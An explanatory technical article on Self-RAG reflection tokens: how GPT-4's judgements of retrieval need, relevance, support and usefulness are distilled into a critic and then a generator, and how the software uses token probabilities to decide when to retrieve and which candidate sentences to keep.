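# Reflection tokens: training a text generator to make its critic's judgements about retrieval and support

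## What are reflection tokens, and why train them into a generator?

Reflection tokens are special items in a language model's vocabulary that stand for judgements instead of words. A model trained to produce them inserts them as it writes its answer, to mark whether it should look something up, whether a retrieved passage is relevant, and whether that passage supports the sentence it has just written. *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and a working system, also called SELF-RAG, which is still the best-documented example.

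A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Self-RAG adds a handful of new tokens to that vocabulary, such as "fully supported", which the model predicts in the same way as any other token. One kind of new token can trigger a search, and the others help the software choose among competing drafts.

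### Retrieval and the models around it

A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that define it, and this knowledge is hard to inspect or update. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around this by fetching passages from a document collection and placing them in the model's input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. In its system, a retriever turns the question into a list of numbers, compares it with stored lists for 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia, and returns the closest matches. A language model, called the generator, then reads the question alongside the retrieved text and writes the answer. Replacing the document collection updates the information the system can use.

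Plain RAG fetches a fixed number of passages for every request, whether or not they are needed. Retrieved passages do little to help with a poem about a sunset, for example, and Asai and colleagues point out that off-topic passages can make an answer worse. They also note that the answer may not follow even a good passage, because ordinary training does not teach the generator to stick to the passages it is given.

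One remedy is to have another model check the work. In Self-RAG this is the critic, a separate language model that reads requests, passages and answers and labels them with judgements. The critic learned to label by copying a stronger model, the teacher, which was OpenAI's GPT-4. This copying is called distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress what a cumbersome group of models had learned into a single model that is easier to deploy. In the simplest version, the smaller student model trains on the teacher's output as if it were the correct answer (*Introduction to Transformers*, 2023), so it learns to match the teacher even when the teacher is wrong.

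Self-RAG does this copying twice. GPT-4 labels some examples, and the critic learns from those labels. The critic then labels a much larger body of text, and the generator learns to produce both the text and the labels. The critic is not used after that. Asai and colleagues say they didn't have GPT-4 label everything because the calls are expensive and work that depends on a proprietary model is hard to reproduce.

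### The four types of token

Self-RAG's judgements fall into four groups, each with its own small set of values. Judgements apply to individual segments, which in Self-RAG are single sentences, except that the usefulness token applies to the whole response.

| Token | What it takes into account | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The request and any text so far | Whether to fetch passages | Yes, no, continue with the passages already fetched |
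| Relevance (IsRel) | The request and one passage | Whether the passage is useful for the request | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Support (IsSup) | The request, one passage and the text just written | How far the passage backs up the text | Fully supported, partially supported, no support |
| Usefulness (IsUse) | The request and the response | How helpful the response appears | 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) |

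The Retrieve token reflects a judgement about the kind of request more than the model's confidence in its own answer. To define the labels, Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether finding outside documents would help produce a better response. One of their worked examples gives the answer as yes for the capital of France, because documents can still help with a widely known fact. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a recent textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), misreads the token as one the model emits when its draft answer is uncertain, which would be a sensible design but doesn't match these instructions. The "continue" value applies when one rich passage can serve several sentences. In a short biography of the footballer Ronaldinho, for example, the system fetched a passage for the opening sentence and kept using it for the next two.

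For support, the instructions reserve the top value for text almost identical to part of the evidence. "Partially supported" means that the text contains major information missing from the passage. The bottom value covers text that the passage either doesn't address or contradicts. Asai and colleagues show a case of contradiction in which the generator wrote that the businessman Rory Tapner had run the bank Coutts since 2010. The passage it was given reported that he stepped down in 2015, and the generator correctly gave its own sentence the bottom support value.

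Usefulness is separate from the other judgements because it does not consider whether the response is factual. In one example for GPT-4, a user asks who the British prime minister is as of 2023. The response is a correct statement about Boris Johnson's years in office, but it is rated 2 because it does not answer the question. Asai and colleagues took the idea of perceived utility from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), a human evaluation of four search engines that write their answers. The engines' responses seemed fluent and useful but often contained unsupported statements. Engines whose answers seemed more useful also tended to have less accurate citations, so a single overall quality score could easily have hidden the problem.

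### One annotated answer

Among the training examples in the Self-RAG paper is a question from Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people typed into Google. The finished sequence looks like this, in order:

| Part of the sequence | Content | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | When season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out | Dataset |
| Retrieve token | Yes | Critic |
| Passage | An encyclopedia entry giving the premiere as October 23, 2016 | Retriever |
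| Relevance token | Relevant | Critic |
| Answer | October 23, 2016 | Dataset |
| Support token | Fully supported | Critic |
| Usefulness token | 5 | Critic |

The generator trains on many thousands of sequences like this one. When the trained system runs, the user supplies the request, the retriever supplies the passage, and the generator writes everything else, including the rows that the critic filled in here.

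### True, supported, and marked as supported

In the *Walking Dead* example, the date is correct, the passage gives it, and the support token records that the passage gives it. Because all three are true here, a reader may mistake the token for a judgement that the date is correct.

Whether a passage supports a statement depends only on those two texts, not on whether the statement is true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test for support by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the passage and s the statement. They deliberately avoid judging whether s is factual and leave the quality of the source to other checks. Self-RAG likewise instructed GPT-4 to assign support labels without using outside knowledge about whether the text was true.

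A system's answers can be supported by sources far more often than they are true. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. Human raters accepted the answer as supported, though it is false. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of adversarial questions, raters found 59.3 percent of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, but in other ratings of the same answers, only 22.4 percent were judged truthful. This happened even though raters, unlike those for Self-RAG, were instructed not to count an answer as supported if they knew it was false. Menick and colleagues partly blame the requirement to quote a source.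 Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so the system has little to quote for the true answer.

A statement can also be true without support. Lewis and colleagues' RAG system correctly answered 11.8 percent of the Natural Questions items for which none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer. The model may have used clues in the documents for some of those answers, and it presumably produced others from its own parameters. A correct answer is therefore not evidence that the system found it in its sources.

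A support token is itself only a prediction, and it can be wrong. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris, named Harris as the author, and marked the passage relevant and the answer fully supported. Human annotators rejected both marks because the passage was about a different book with a similar title. If nothing outside the generator checks its support tokens, it is certifying its own text, and a reader who sees only the token cannot tell the Harris answer from the *Walking Dead* one.

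The probability that the generator gives a reflection token would help if it were well calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the judgement is right. Of all the sentences that a calibrated generator rates as 90 percent likely to be fully supported, about 90 percent are.

### Why put the critic inside

A developer with a working critic could keep it running alongside the generator. Corrective RAG, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes alongside Self-RAG, does something close to this. While the system runs, a separate model called a retrieval evaluator grades each document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect, and the system falls back on a web search when no document is good enough. This means loading another model and consulting it on each request. Self-RAG avoids that, and the developer doesn't have to host the critic during the generator's training either, because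 the critic finishes its labelling before that training begins.

Reflection tokens were also attractive in 2023 because they were expected to make training cheaper. Developers commonly taught a generator judgement through reinforcement learning, as they did with GopherCite. A reward model scores the generator's outputs, and training pushes the generator towards higher scores. The reward model has to run throughout training, whereas Self-RAG's labels are already in the text and the generator learns them by ordinary next-token prediction. Asai and colleagues claim that this makes training far cheaper. The claim is plausible given how the two procedures work, but they did not run a side-by-side comparison.

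One drawback of Self-RAG's method is that its critic labelled answers from existing datasets, so it never graded the trained generator's own sentences. A judge that runs during training can grade what the model produces, and developers still use one. *RE-Searcher* (2025), for example, trains a searching model by reinforcement learning. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checks whether the searching model's judgement of each search result is correct, and the result of that check feeds into the reward.

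Reflection tokens also let an operator adjust the system after training. Each judgement comes with a probability, so the operator can give support more weight when citations matter, or make the system search less often for creative writing, without retraining. A model whose preferences were trained in through reinforcement learning usually needs more training to change the balance. This control requires extra writing, which offsets some of the work saved by dropping the critic. When Self-RAG retrieves, the generator writes a separate candidate continuation for each passage (five passages by default), and the tokens then help to rank them.

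### Where the idea came from

Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues released in October 2023, combines two older techniques, control tokens and reward models. Control tokens are special markers that steer what a model writes next, as in CTRL, a language model from 2019. Reward models grade text after a generator has written it. They came from work on reinforcement learning from human preferences, which goes back to at least 2017 and had reached language models by 2019. Self-RAG puts the grades into the generator's vocabulary as tokens. The Retrieve token steers the generator much as a control token does, while the other three grade a passage or a piece of text.

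The generators in the paper were versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They are small and dated now, but researchers still use them. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in retrieval systems, runs the released 7-billion-parameter model and uses its tokens as scores. When the model emits no relevance or support token, the benchmark fills in 0.5.

### What stays behind when the critic goes

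Self-RAG's generator learns the critic's mistakes and applies them to sentences the critic never saw. An operator could replace a faulty critic if it were a separate model, but Self-RAG's generator uses the same parameters to make these judgements and to write its answers, so the part that judges can't be replaced on its own.

Such a fault can start in the instructions given to the teacher, GPT-4. The worked example for support labels rates a sentence about the uses of word embeddings, which represent words as numbers, as fully supported. Yet the sentence lists text classification and synonyms among those uses, the passage mentions neither, and the same instructions reserve that rating for near-identical text. If GPT-4 picked up that leniency, the critic could have learned it from GPT-4's labels and the generator from the critic's. The central question about reflection tokens is how much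 error passes down this chain, and whether anyone can detect or correct it once only the generator is left.

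## How are the critic's judgements made and trained into the generator?

Self-RAG's judgements pass from GPT-4 to the critic and from the critic to the generator. Each stage finishes before the next one begins, so nothing the generator writes can change a label. Asai and colleagues worked in four steps:

| Step | Model at work | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Label a sample | GPT-4 | Requests and answers from existing datasets, with passages where the judgement needs them | 46,923 labels |
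| 2. Train the critic | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | GPT-4's labels | One critic for all four kinds of token |
| 3. Annotate the full collection | The critic and the retriever | 145,619 requests with their answers | The same answers with passages and tokens inserted |
| 4. Train the generator | Llama 2, 7 or 13 billion parameters | The annotated answers | A generator that writes both text and tokens |

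The retriever helps with the third step but learns nothing from it. Asai and colleagues used an existing one, Contriever, without training it further.

### GPT-4 labels a sample

Asai and colleagues randomly sampled cases from the datasets they would later use for the generator, and had GPT-4 make one kind of judgement at a time. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or more labelled examples, and the case to judge.

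GPT-4 received two kinds of prompt for the Retrieve token. The first included only the request. The second, used partway through an answer, also included a passage, any earlier sentences and the next sentence, and GPT-4 decided whether the passage was enough to verify that next sentence. The generator's task is harder because it must produce the Retrieve token before the next sentence exists.

| Token | Worked examples printed in the paper | Labels kept | Average per possible value |
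|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 7 in the first prompt, 1 in the second | 12,594 | About 4,200 |
| Relevance | 2 | 19,317 | About 9,700 |
| Support | 1 | 11,181 | About 3,700 |
| Usefulness | 2 | 3,831 | About 770 |

These counts exclude replies that Asai and colleagues discarded for breaking the required format or naming a category that wasn't on the list. Usefulness has the most values and the fewest labels, so the critic had much less training data for it than for relevance.

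The worked examples show where Asai and colleagues set some of the boundaries between labels. One of the two relevance examples pairs a query about the minimum age for the US House of Representatives with a passage about the Senate. The passage is labelled "irrelevant" because it doesn't help with the request, even though its topic is closely related. One of the usefulness examples is a request for ten tourist attractions in Tokyo with detailed descriptions. The response lists seven names without describing any of them, and it gets a 3.

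On the support scale, GPT-4 could choose "fully supported" only for output almost identical to part of the evidence. "Partially supported" was for output containing major information missing from the evidence, such as an answer about two concepts when the passage covers only one.

A faithful paraphrase fits neither description. Suppose the passage gives the premiere date of a television season as October 23, 2016, and the answer is that the first episode aired in late October of that year. The wording is not almost identical, but the passage isn't missing any major information either. Elsewhere in the paper, Asai and colleagues define full support more broadly, as support for every statement that needs verifying, and the paraphrase would meet this definition. For such cases, GPT-4 had only one printed example as a guide, the leniently rated sentence about word embeddings.

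The worked examples also include explanations, but each one comes after the rating. A language model writes from left to right, so if GPT-4 followed this format, its explanation could not have influenced its rating. The critic trains only on the rating.

Asai and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperature 1, so it picked each word at random in proportion to the word's probability. A borderline case could therefore have received a different label on a second run.

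### The critic learns to predict GPT-4's labels

The critic begins as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is also the starting point for the smaller generator. Asai and colleagues pooled the labels for all four kinds of token and trained a single critic on them. Its training objective is to

*maximise the average of log p(r | x, y)*

Here x is the request, y is the answer, r is the label GPT-4 chose, and p is the probability the critic gives to that label. For relevance and support, the critic also reads a passage, which the formula omits for brevity.

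The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the critic gives GPT-4's label a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3, more than twenty times as large. Only the label counts towards the penalty, so the critic reads the request and the answer but doesn't learn to write them.

This formula doesn't measure whether GPT-4 was right. When GPT-4 labels similar cases inconsistently, the critic does best by matching the proportions. If GPT-4 marks 70 percent of such cases "partially supported" and 30 percent "fully supported", the critic's ideal probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. These probabilities describe how GPT-4 behaves, and they don't reach the generator. The critic writes a single value into each slot of the training data, so a label it barely preferred looks the same as one it was sure of. On cases held back from the critic's training,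 its agreement with GPT-4 ranged from 73.5 percent for usefulness to 93.8 percent for the Retrieve token.

Asai and colleagues added the reflection tokens to the vocabularies of both the critic and the generator, according to the notes to their released code. A model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers. A new token needs its own list, which training adjusts until the token is useful for making predictions. Self-RAG needs thirteen such tokens, one for each possible value.

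The released command for training the critic differs from the recipe in the paper. Asai and colleagues give one recipe there for all their models, with three passes through the data and 128 examples per update. The command also makes three passes, but it uses 16 examples per update and a different schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. There is no evidence that these differences matter much.

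### The critic annotates the full collection

Each of the 145,619 pairs consists of a request and the reference answer that its dataset supplies. About 63 percent of the pairs come from general collections of instructions and responses. The largest is GPT-4 Alpaca, which has 26,168 pairs with answers written by GPT-4. The remaining 53,611 pairs come from datasets that rely more on factual knowledge, such as Natural Questions, FEVER (a fact-checking dataset) and Wizard of Wikipedia (a set of conversations based on encyclopedia articles).

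Asai and colleagues processed each pair as follows:

1. The critic reads the pair and judges whether retrieval would help. If it would not, the answer gets no passages, and the critic only has to grade its usefulness.
2. If retrieval would help, the retriever searches for passages using the request and the entire reference answer.
3. spaCy, a text-processing library, splits the answer into sentences.
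4. For each sentence, the critic decides again whether retrieval is needed, taking into account the request, the preceding sentences and the passage from the first search. A sentence that doesn't need retrieval goes into the record without a new passage.
5. For a sentence that does need it, the retriever supplies several candidate passages. The critic labels them for relevance and for how well they support the sentence.
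6. One candidate goes into the record in front of the sentence, along with its labels.
7. After the last sentence, the critic grades the usefulness of the whole answer.

In step 6, a passage qualifies if the critic marked it as relevant and as at least partly supporting the sentence. If several passages qualify, the record gets the one with the highest retriever score. If none qualifies, the record gets one of the candidates at random.

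Suppose, for example, that the retriever returns four passages for a sentence and the critic labels them like this:

| Retriever's ranking | Relevance | Support | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant | No support | No |
| 2 | Relevant | Partially supported | Yes, and goes into the record |
| 3 | Relevant | Fully supported | Yes, but ranks lower |
| 4 | Irrelevant | None given | No |

The third passage supports the whole sentence, but the rule picks the second because it treats full and partial support alike. The generator can be trained on the labels "irrelevant" and "no support" only when no candidate qualifies and the rule picks one at random. If the rule instead dropped sentences with no qualifying candidate, the training data would contain neither label.

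The fourth passage has no support label because, according to the paper's main text, the critic judges support only for passages it has marked relevant. In the appendix's pseudocode, however, it judges support for every passage. The printed training records agree with the main text. In one, an answer about delegating tasks includes a passage on joint application design, a method of running workshops. The critic marked the passage irrelevant, and no support token follows the next sentence. The discrepancy doesn't affect which passage is chosen, since an irrelevant one can't qualify either way.

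The search in step 2 uses the answer as well as the question. In the *Walking Dead* example, the query contains the date of the premiere, which makes it easier to find a passage with that date. When the finished system is running, the answer doesn't exist yet, so the retriever has only the request and what the generator has written so far. Asai and colleagues describe their training data as precisely mimicking the process at run time. The order of the tokens and passages does match, but the training passages were found with a better query than the generator will have.

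### One record from start to finish

The *Walking Dead* record has only one passage and a three-word answer. A longer record from GPT-4 Alpaca shows how annotation works when an answer has several sentences. The last column identifies the parts that count towards the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The generator learns to predict these parts and only reads the others.

| Order | Content | Source | Counts towards the loss? |
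|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to identify the two types of computer memory | Dataset | No |
| 2 | Retrieve token: yes | Critic | Yes |
| 3 | A passage that defines computer memory | Retriever | No |
| 4 | Relevance token: relevant | Critic | Yes |
| 5 | A sentence describing primary memory as memory that the computer can directly access and manipulate | Dataset | Yes |
| 6 | Support token: fully supported | Critic | Yes |
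| 7 | Retrieve token: yes | Critic | Yes |
| 8 | A passage on volatile and non-volatile memory | Retriever | No |
| 9 | Relevance token: relevant | Critic | Yes |
| 10 | A sentence explaining that primary memory is fast but loses its data when the power goes off | Dataset | Yes |
| 11 | Support token: partially supported | Critic | Yes |
| 12 | The rest of the answer, annotated in the same way | Dataset, critic and retriever | Yes, except for any passages |
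| 13 | Usefulness token: 5 | Critic | Yes |

The label in row 11 is reasonable, because the second passage describes volatile memory as fast but doesn't mention what happens to the data when the power goes off. The label in row 6 is more generous. The closest wording to "directly access and manipulate" in the first passage is that memory stores information "for immediate use", which makes the match a loose paraphrase, not almost identical wording. The critic still labelled it "fully supported", and the generator trains on that label as though it were correct.

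### The generator learns the text and the tokens together

The generator's training objective is to

*maximise the average of log p(y, r | x)*

The symbols have the same meanings as before, except that r now stands for all the reflection tokens in a record, which the critic supplied. More importantly, y has moved to the left of the bar, because the generator has to predict the answer as well as the labels, whereas the critic predicts a label for an answer it has already read. The generator predicts the answer and labels one token at a time, interleaved as in the table.

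Token by token, this amounts to minimising

*loss = −(m₁ log p₁ + m₂ log p₂ + … + mₙ log pₙ)*

where p₁ is the probability that the generator gives to the first token of the record, p₂ is the probability that it gives to the second token after reading the first, and so on. Each m is a switch. It is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for a token in the request or in a retrieved passage. Setting it to 0 is called masking.

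The generator can still use a masked passage. When it predicts the sentence in row 5, its input includes the passage in row 3, and training rewards it for using whatever in that passage makes the sentence easier to predict. Masking only removes the penalty for failing to predict the passage itself. Without masking, much of the training would go into reproducing encyclopedia text. The *Walking Dead* passage is dozens of words long and the answer is three, so the passage would account for most of that record's loss. The generator could also learn to generate passages where the retriever should supply them.

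The released model behaves as one would hope after this kind of training. In a demonstration published with the code, Asai and colleagues asked it about the difference between llamas and alpacas without giving it a passage. It wrote "Sure!", the token that calls for a search, and two copies of the marker that opens a passage, but it did not make up a passage. Once they supplied one between the proper markers, it marked the passage relevant, wrote a sentence based on it, and marked that sentence fully supported. The accompanying notes advise developers who use their own training script to mask the passages.

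A judgement's position in the record determines what it can influence. The relevance token comes before the sentence, so the generator can learn to write differently after "relevant" than after "irrelevant". In the record about delegation, the sentence after the irrelevant passage is about a graphic designer who designs invitations, and it doesn't draw on the passage. Records like this train the generator to continue without a passage that doesn't help. The support token comes after the sentence, so it can't affect that sentence's wording, but the software can use it to choose between finished candidates.

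The generator also learns to write text that the critic graded poorly. One of the printed records is a reply in a conversation about German shepherds, which the critic rated 2 out of 5 for usefulness and whose last sentence it marked only partially supported. The generator trains on the words of this reply with the same weight as on the words of an answer rated 5. In reinforcement learning, a low reward would push the model away from such a reply, but here the generator learns both to produce the reply and to give it a 2. The low grade has an effect only if the software uses it to prefer another candidate.

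The loss gives reflection tokens no special weight. They are a small fraction of what the generator has to predict in a long answer, but a substantial share in the *Walking Dead* record, which has four of them and only three words of answer. Short factual questions therefore train the generator proportionally more on judging than long answers do.

The training was modest in scale, with three passes through the collection taking roughly 3,400 updates at 128 records per update. Asai and colleagues report using four Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Their code notes list the same hardware for the larger generator but eight 40-gigabyte A100s for the smaller one. Memory limited each record to 2,048 tokens for the smaller generator and 1,524 for the larger. Passages take up part of that space even though they don't count towards the loss.

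### The labels describe someone else's sentences

All the support and usefulness labels apply to reference answers from people or other models. When in use, the generator has to apply these labels to its own sentences.

This matters most for support. During training, the answer is fixed and the passage varies. If the reference answer is sound, as it usually should be, a "no support" label mostly means that the search found no passage to back it up. At run time, the generator can also make mistakes when the passage is good, such as getting a date wrong or adding a detail that isn't in the passage. Self-RAG's training data contains such mistakes only where a reference answer happens to resemble one. The generator may still detect them, as it did when it gave the lowest support value to its own false sentence about Rory Tapner, but Asai and colleagues did not train it on a collection of its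 own errors.

Many of the reference answers also had no source. The computer-memory answer wasn't written from the two passages in its record. The retriever found them afterwards, and the generator then trained on the sequence as though the passages had come first. *Post-training an LLM for RAG?* (2025) identifies this as a general weakness of training on retrieved text. Fine-tuning a model on answers with added passages can improve its use of retrieval, but it can also make the model hallucinate. The paper attributes the hallucination to answers that are unlike what the model would write itself and to passages that don't match their answers. It proposes training the model on demonstrations that it has generated.

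Self-RAG's critic labels some of these mismatches, whereas plain fine-tuning on retrieved passages labels none. But the generator still learns to write the mismatched answers, and the accuracy of the labels depends on the critic's judgement. Asai and colleagues could have had the critic grade sentences from a partly trained generator and added those to the data, but they would then have needed to run the critic again during training and repeat the labelling as the generator's writing changed.

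## How do token probabilities control retrieval and the choice of text?

A trained generator gives every possible value of a reflection token a probability, and the software that runs the generator can read them all. If "fully supported" gets 0.60 and "partially supported" gets 0.30, the generator writes "fully supported", but the software can use both probabilities to score the drafted sentence. Self-RAG uses these probabilities to decide when to fetch passages and which of several drafted sentences to keep.

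### How the system writes one sentence

The run-time algorithm of Asai and colleagues builds an answer one segment at a time:

1. The generator reads the request and any text so far, and predicts the Retrieve token.
2. If the prediction calls for a search, the retriever looks for passages using the request and the previous sentence.
3. The generator reads each passage separately. For each one, it predicts the relevance token and writes a candidate for the next sentence.
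4. The generator predicts the support and usefulness tokens for each candidate.
5. The software scores the candidates and keeps the best.

If the generator predicts that no search is needed, it writes the next sentence without a passage and grades only the sentence's usefulness. The printed algorithm has no branch for "continue", but in the Ronaldinho biography the system reuses a passage when the retrieval token has that value.

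Within a sentence, the generator always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding). Candidates that continue the same text therefore differ only because their passages differ, so choosing a sentence amounts to choosing a passage. If none of the passages contains the answer, good scoring can't supply it. Each sentence also uses at most one passage, so the generator can't combine facts from two passages in a single sentence unless it can produce one of the facts without a passage.

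Asai and colleagues simplify the search step in their released evaluation code. They supply the test questions with passages already attached, and their script for long answers can choose among these passages without searching again after each sentence.

### When to fetch passages

The simplest rule is to fetch passages whenever the generator writes "yes" for the Retrieve token. Self-RAG's default is to compare a ratio with a threshold, δ, and fetch passages if

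*p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ*

Dividing by the sum excludes the probability given to other tokens. If "yes" gets 0.24 and "no" gets 0.56, the generator would write "no", but the ratio is 0.30, so the software still fetches passages at the default threshold of 0.2. At that threshold, it searches unless "no" is at least four times as probable as "yes".

Asai and colleagues set the threshold to 0.2 for most tasks to encourage frequent retrieval. They lowered it to 0 for ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions that need long answers, because the benchmark they used scores those answers on their citations. Any probability above zero then triggers retrieval. The released command for ASQA gets the same result by using a mode that always retrieves. There is also a mode that never retrieves.

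The main text of the paper also includes "continue" in the denominator. If "yes" gets 0.12, "no" 0.38 and "continue" 0.50, the formula above gives 0.24, which is high enough for the software to fetch new passages. The main text's version gives 0.12, which is too low. The difference should matter mostly in the middle of an answer, when there is already a passage to continue with.

When Asai and colleagues raised the threshold on two datasets, the system retrieved much less often on both, but accuracy fell more on one than on the other.

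### How the software scores a candidate

Each candidate gets three scores from its reflection tokens:

*relevance = p(relevant) / (p(relevant) + p(irrelevant))*

*support = (p(fully) + 0.5 × p(partially)) / (p(fully) + p(partially) + p(no support))*

*usefulness = (−p(1) − 0.5 × p(2) + 0.5 × p(4) + p(5)) / (p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5))*

A usefulness rating of 3 counts as zero, so it appears only in the denominator. The software then adds the three scores, each multiplied by a weight w, to the probability of the sentence itself:

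*total = p(sentence) + w₁ × relevance + w₂ × support + w₃ × usefulness*

The default weights are 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The usefulness score runs from −1 to 1, while the other two run from 0 to 1, so each score can change the total by at most one point despite the smaller weight on usefulness.

Here is how the formulas treat two invented candidates whose sentences are equally probable. The totals leave out that shared probability.

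| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "relevant" | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Probabilities of full, partial and no support | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Probabilities of usefulness 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0 |
| Relevance score | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Support score | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| Usefulness score | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| **Total with default weights** | **1.975** | **1.85** |
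| **Total with support weight doubled** | **2.725** | **2.775** |

With the default weights, A leads by 0.30 points on relevance and usefulness combined and B leads by 0.175 on support, so A wins. Doubling the support weight raises B's lead on support to 0.35, so B wins. The order changes at a support weight of about 1.7.

The half credit for partial support comes from the paper's appendix. The main text has a simpler version that counts only the best value of each token, so the support score is the normalised probability of "fully supported". With the default weights and the numbers in the table, both candidates score 1.75 under the simpler version.

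Half credit also makes a middling support score ambiguous. A score of 0.5 can mean that the generator put all its probability on partial support, or that it split its probability evenly between full support and none. An operator would probably want to treat those two cases differently, but can't tell them apart from the score alone.

Normalising can also hide how little probability the generator gave to any of the reflection tokens being compared. If "relevant" has a probability of 0.0009 and "irrelevant" 0.0001, the relevance score is 0.90, the same as candidate A's. The usefulness score seems most exposed to this problem, because the algorithm grades usefulness after every sentence, whereas the training records contain a usefulness token only at the end of the answer. Partway through an answer, the generator has learned to predict something else, such as a Retrieve token.

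The remaining term is the probability of the sentence, which shrinks with length because it is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.12, and forty give about 0.015. The printed formula doesn't correct for this, so it favours short sentences, though never by more than one point. In the released code, this term is optional, as are the support and usefulness terms.

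For tasks with a fixed list of answers, Asai and colleagues' software adds up the scores of all the candidates that give the same answer. It does this for PubHealth, a set of public health claims to mark true or false, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Three "true" candidates that score 1.4 each would beat two "false" candidates that score 1.9 each, by 4.2 to 3.8, even though each "false" candidate scores higher.

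### How sentences become an answer

For a short answer, the software usually retrieves once and keeps the highest-scoring candidate. In a long answer, the best opening sentence may not lead to the best answer overall, so Self-RAG uses beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once. Wang, Wang and Nie (2025), in *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, count beam search among the techniques that improve a model's output by using more computation when it runs, without further training.

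Self-RAG's beam search compares sequences at the end of each sentence, rather than after each token as ordinary beam search does. With five passages and the default beam width of two, the generator writes five opening sentences and the software keeps the best two. The generator then writes up to five continuations of each, and the software keeps the best two of up to ten resulting sequences. The search continues until the answers end or reach a maximum depth, which is six steps by default and seven in the released commands for long answers. The software then returns the best sequence.

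Suppose candidates A and B are the two surviving openings, with totals of 1.975 and 1.85. The best continuation of A scores 1.30, and the best continuation of B scores 1.60. The paper doesn't specify how the scores of successive sentences combine, but if they are added, B's sequence scores 3.45 and A's scores 3.275. With a beam width of 1, the software would have dropped B after the opening sentence. Even a width of 2 permanently discards an opening that ranks third, but a wider beam would require more computation.

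### What happens when support counts for more

Asai and colleagues varied the support weight on ASQA without changing the 7-billion-parameter generator. Raising the weight increased citation precision, which measures whether the cited passages support the answer's claims, but lowered the score on MAUVE, which measures fluency by how closely a model's text resembles human text.

The benchmark's citation measure uses a separate 11-billion-parameter model to check whether one text follows from another. The gain in precision therefore suggests that the generator's support probabilities are informative, because giving more weight to noise should not have improved scores from a different model. Removing the support score from the beam search also made results on ASQA worse, though that test used only 150 questions and a generator trained on 50,000 examples, about a third of the full collection.

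Asai and colleagues explain the loss of fluency by noting that longer, more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the citations don't fully support. The evaluation of generative search engines from which they took the idea of perceived utility had found a similar tension. A high support weight therefore favours sentences that stay close to a passage, and a text made of them may read less naturally.

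The experiment covers one generator and one dataset, ASQA, which also supplied 3,897 of the generator's training examples. The weight may therefore have a weaker effect on unfamiliar kinds of question. It can only promote sentences that the generator has already written, and it also promotes those that the generator wrongly rates highly.

### Discarding a sentence or only marking it down

The weighted sum is a soft constraint, because a poor support score lowers a sentence's total but doesn't rule the sentence out. Asai and colleagues also describe a hard constraint, in which the software discards any candidate the generator marks with an undesirable token such as "no support".

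A hard rule would have removed the false sentence about Rory Tapner, which appears in the published output even though the generator gave it the lowest support value.

A soft score can also prefer an unsupported sentence to a supported one. Hosseini and Eftekhari (2026), in *Allo-Self-RAG*, object that strength in relevance and usefulness can make up for a lack of support. Their example gives equal weight to the three scores, but the problem also arises with Self-RAG's defaults, as these invented figures show:

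| Candidate | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Default total | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic and helpful, but contradicted | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Discarded |
| Duller, but mostly supported | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | Kept |

An operator could fix this case by raising the support weight to 2, which would put the supported sentence ahead, 2.1 to 1.5. But no single weight works in every case, because a large enough lead in relevance and usefulness can still outweigh a small deficit in support.

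A hard rule can reject every candidate. If the generator marks all five "no support", the software must leave the sentence out, search again or decline to answer, and Asai and colleagues don't specify which. A small difference in probability can also decide whether a sentence is kept. A sentence with probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 for full, partial and no support is kept, while one with 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 is rejected. Neither kind of constraint catches a confident mistake, such as the answer that named Sam Harris as the author of *The Lie*, because both depend on the same token.

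Asai and colleagues report no test of the hard rule for support. Their experiment labelled "hard constraints" is about retrieval, and compares fetching passages when the generator writes "yes" with using the threshold to decide when to fetch them.

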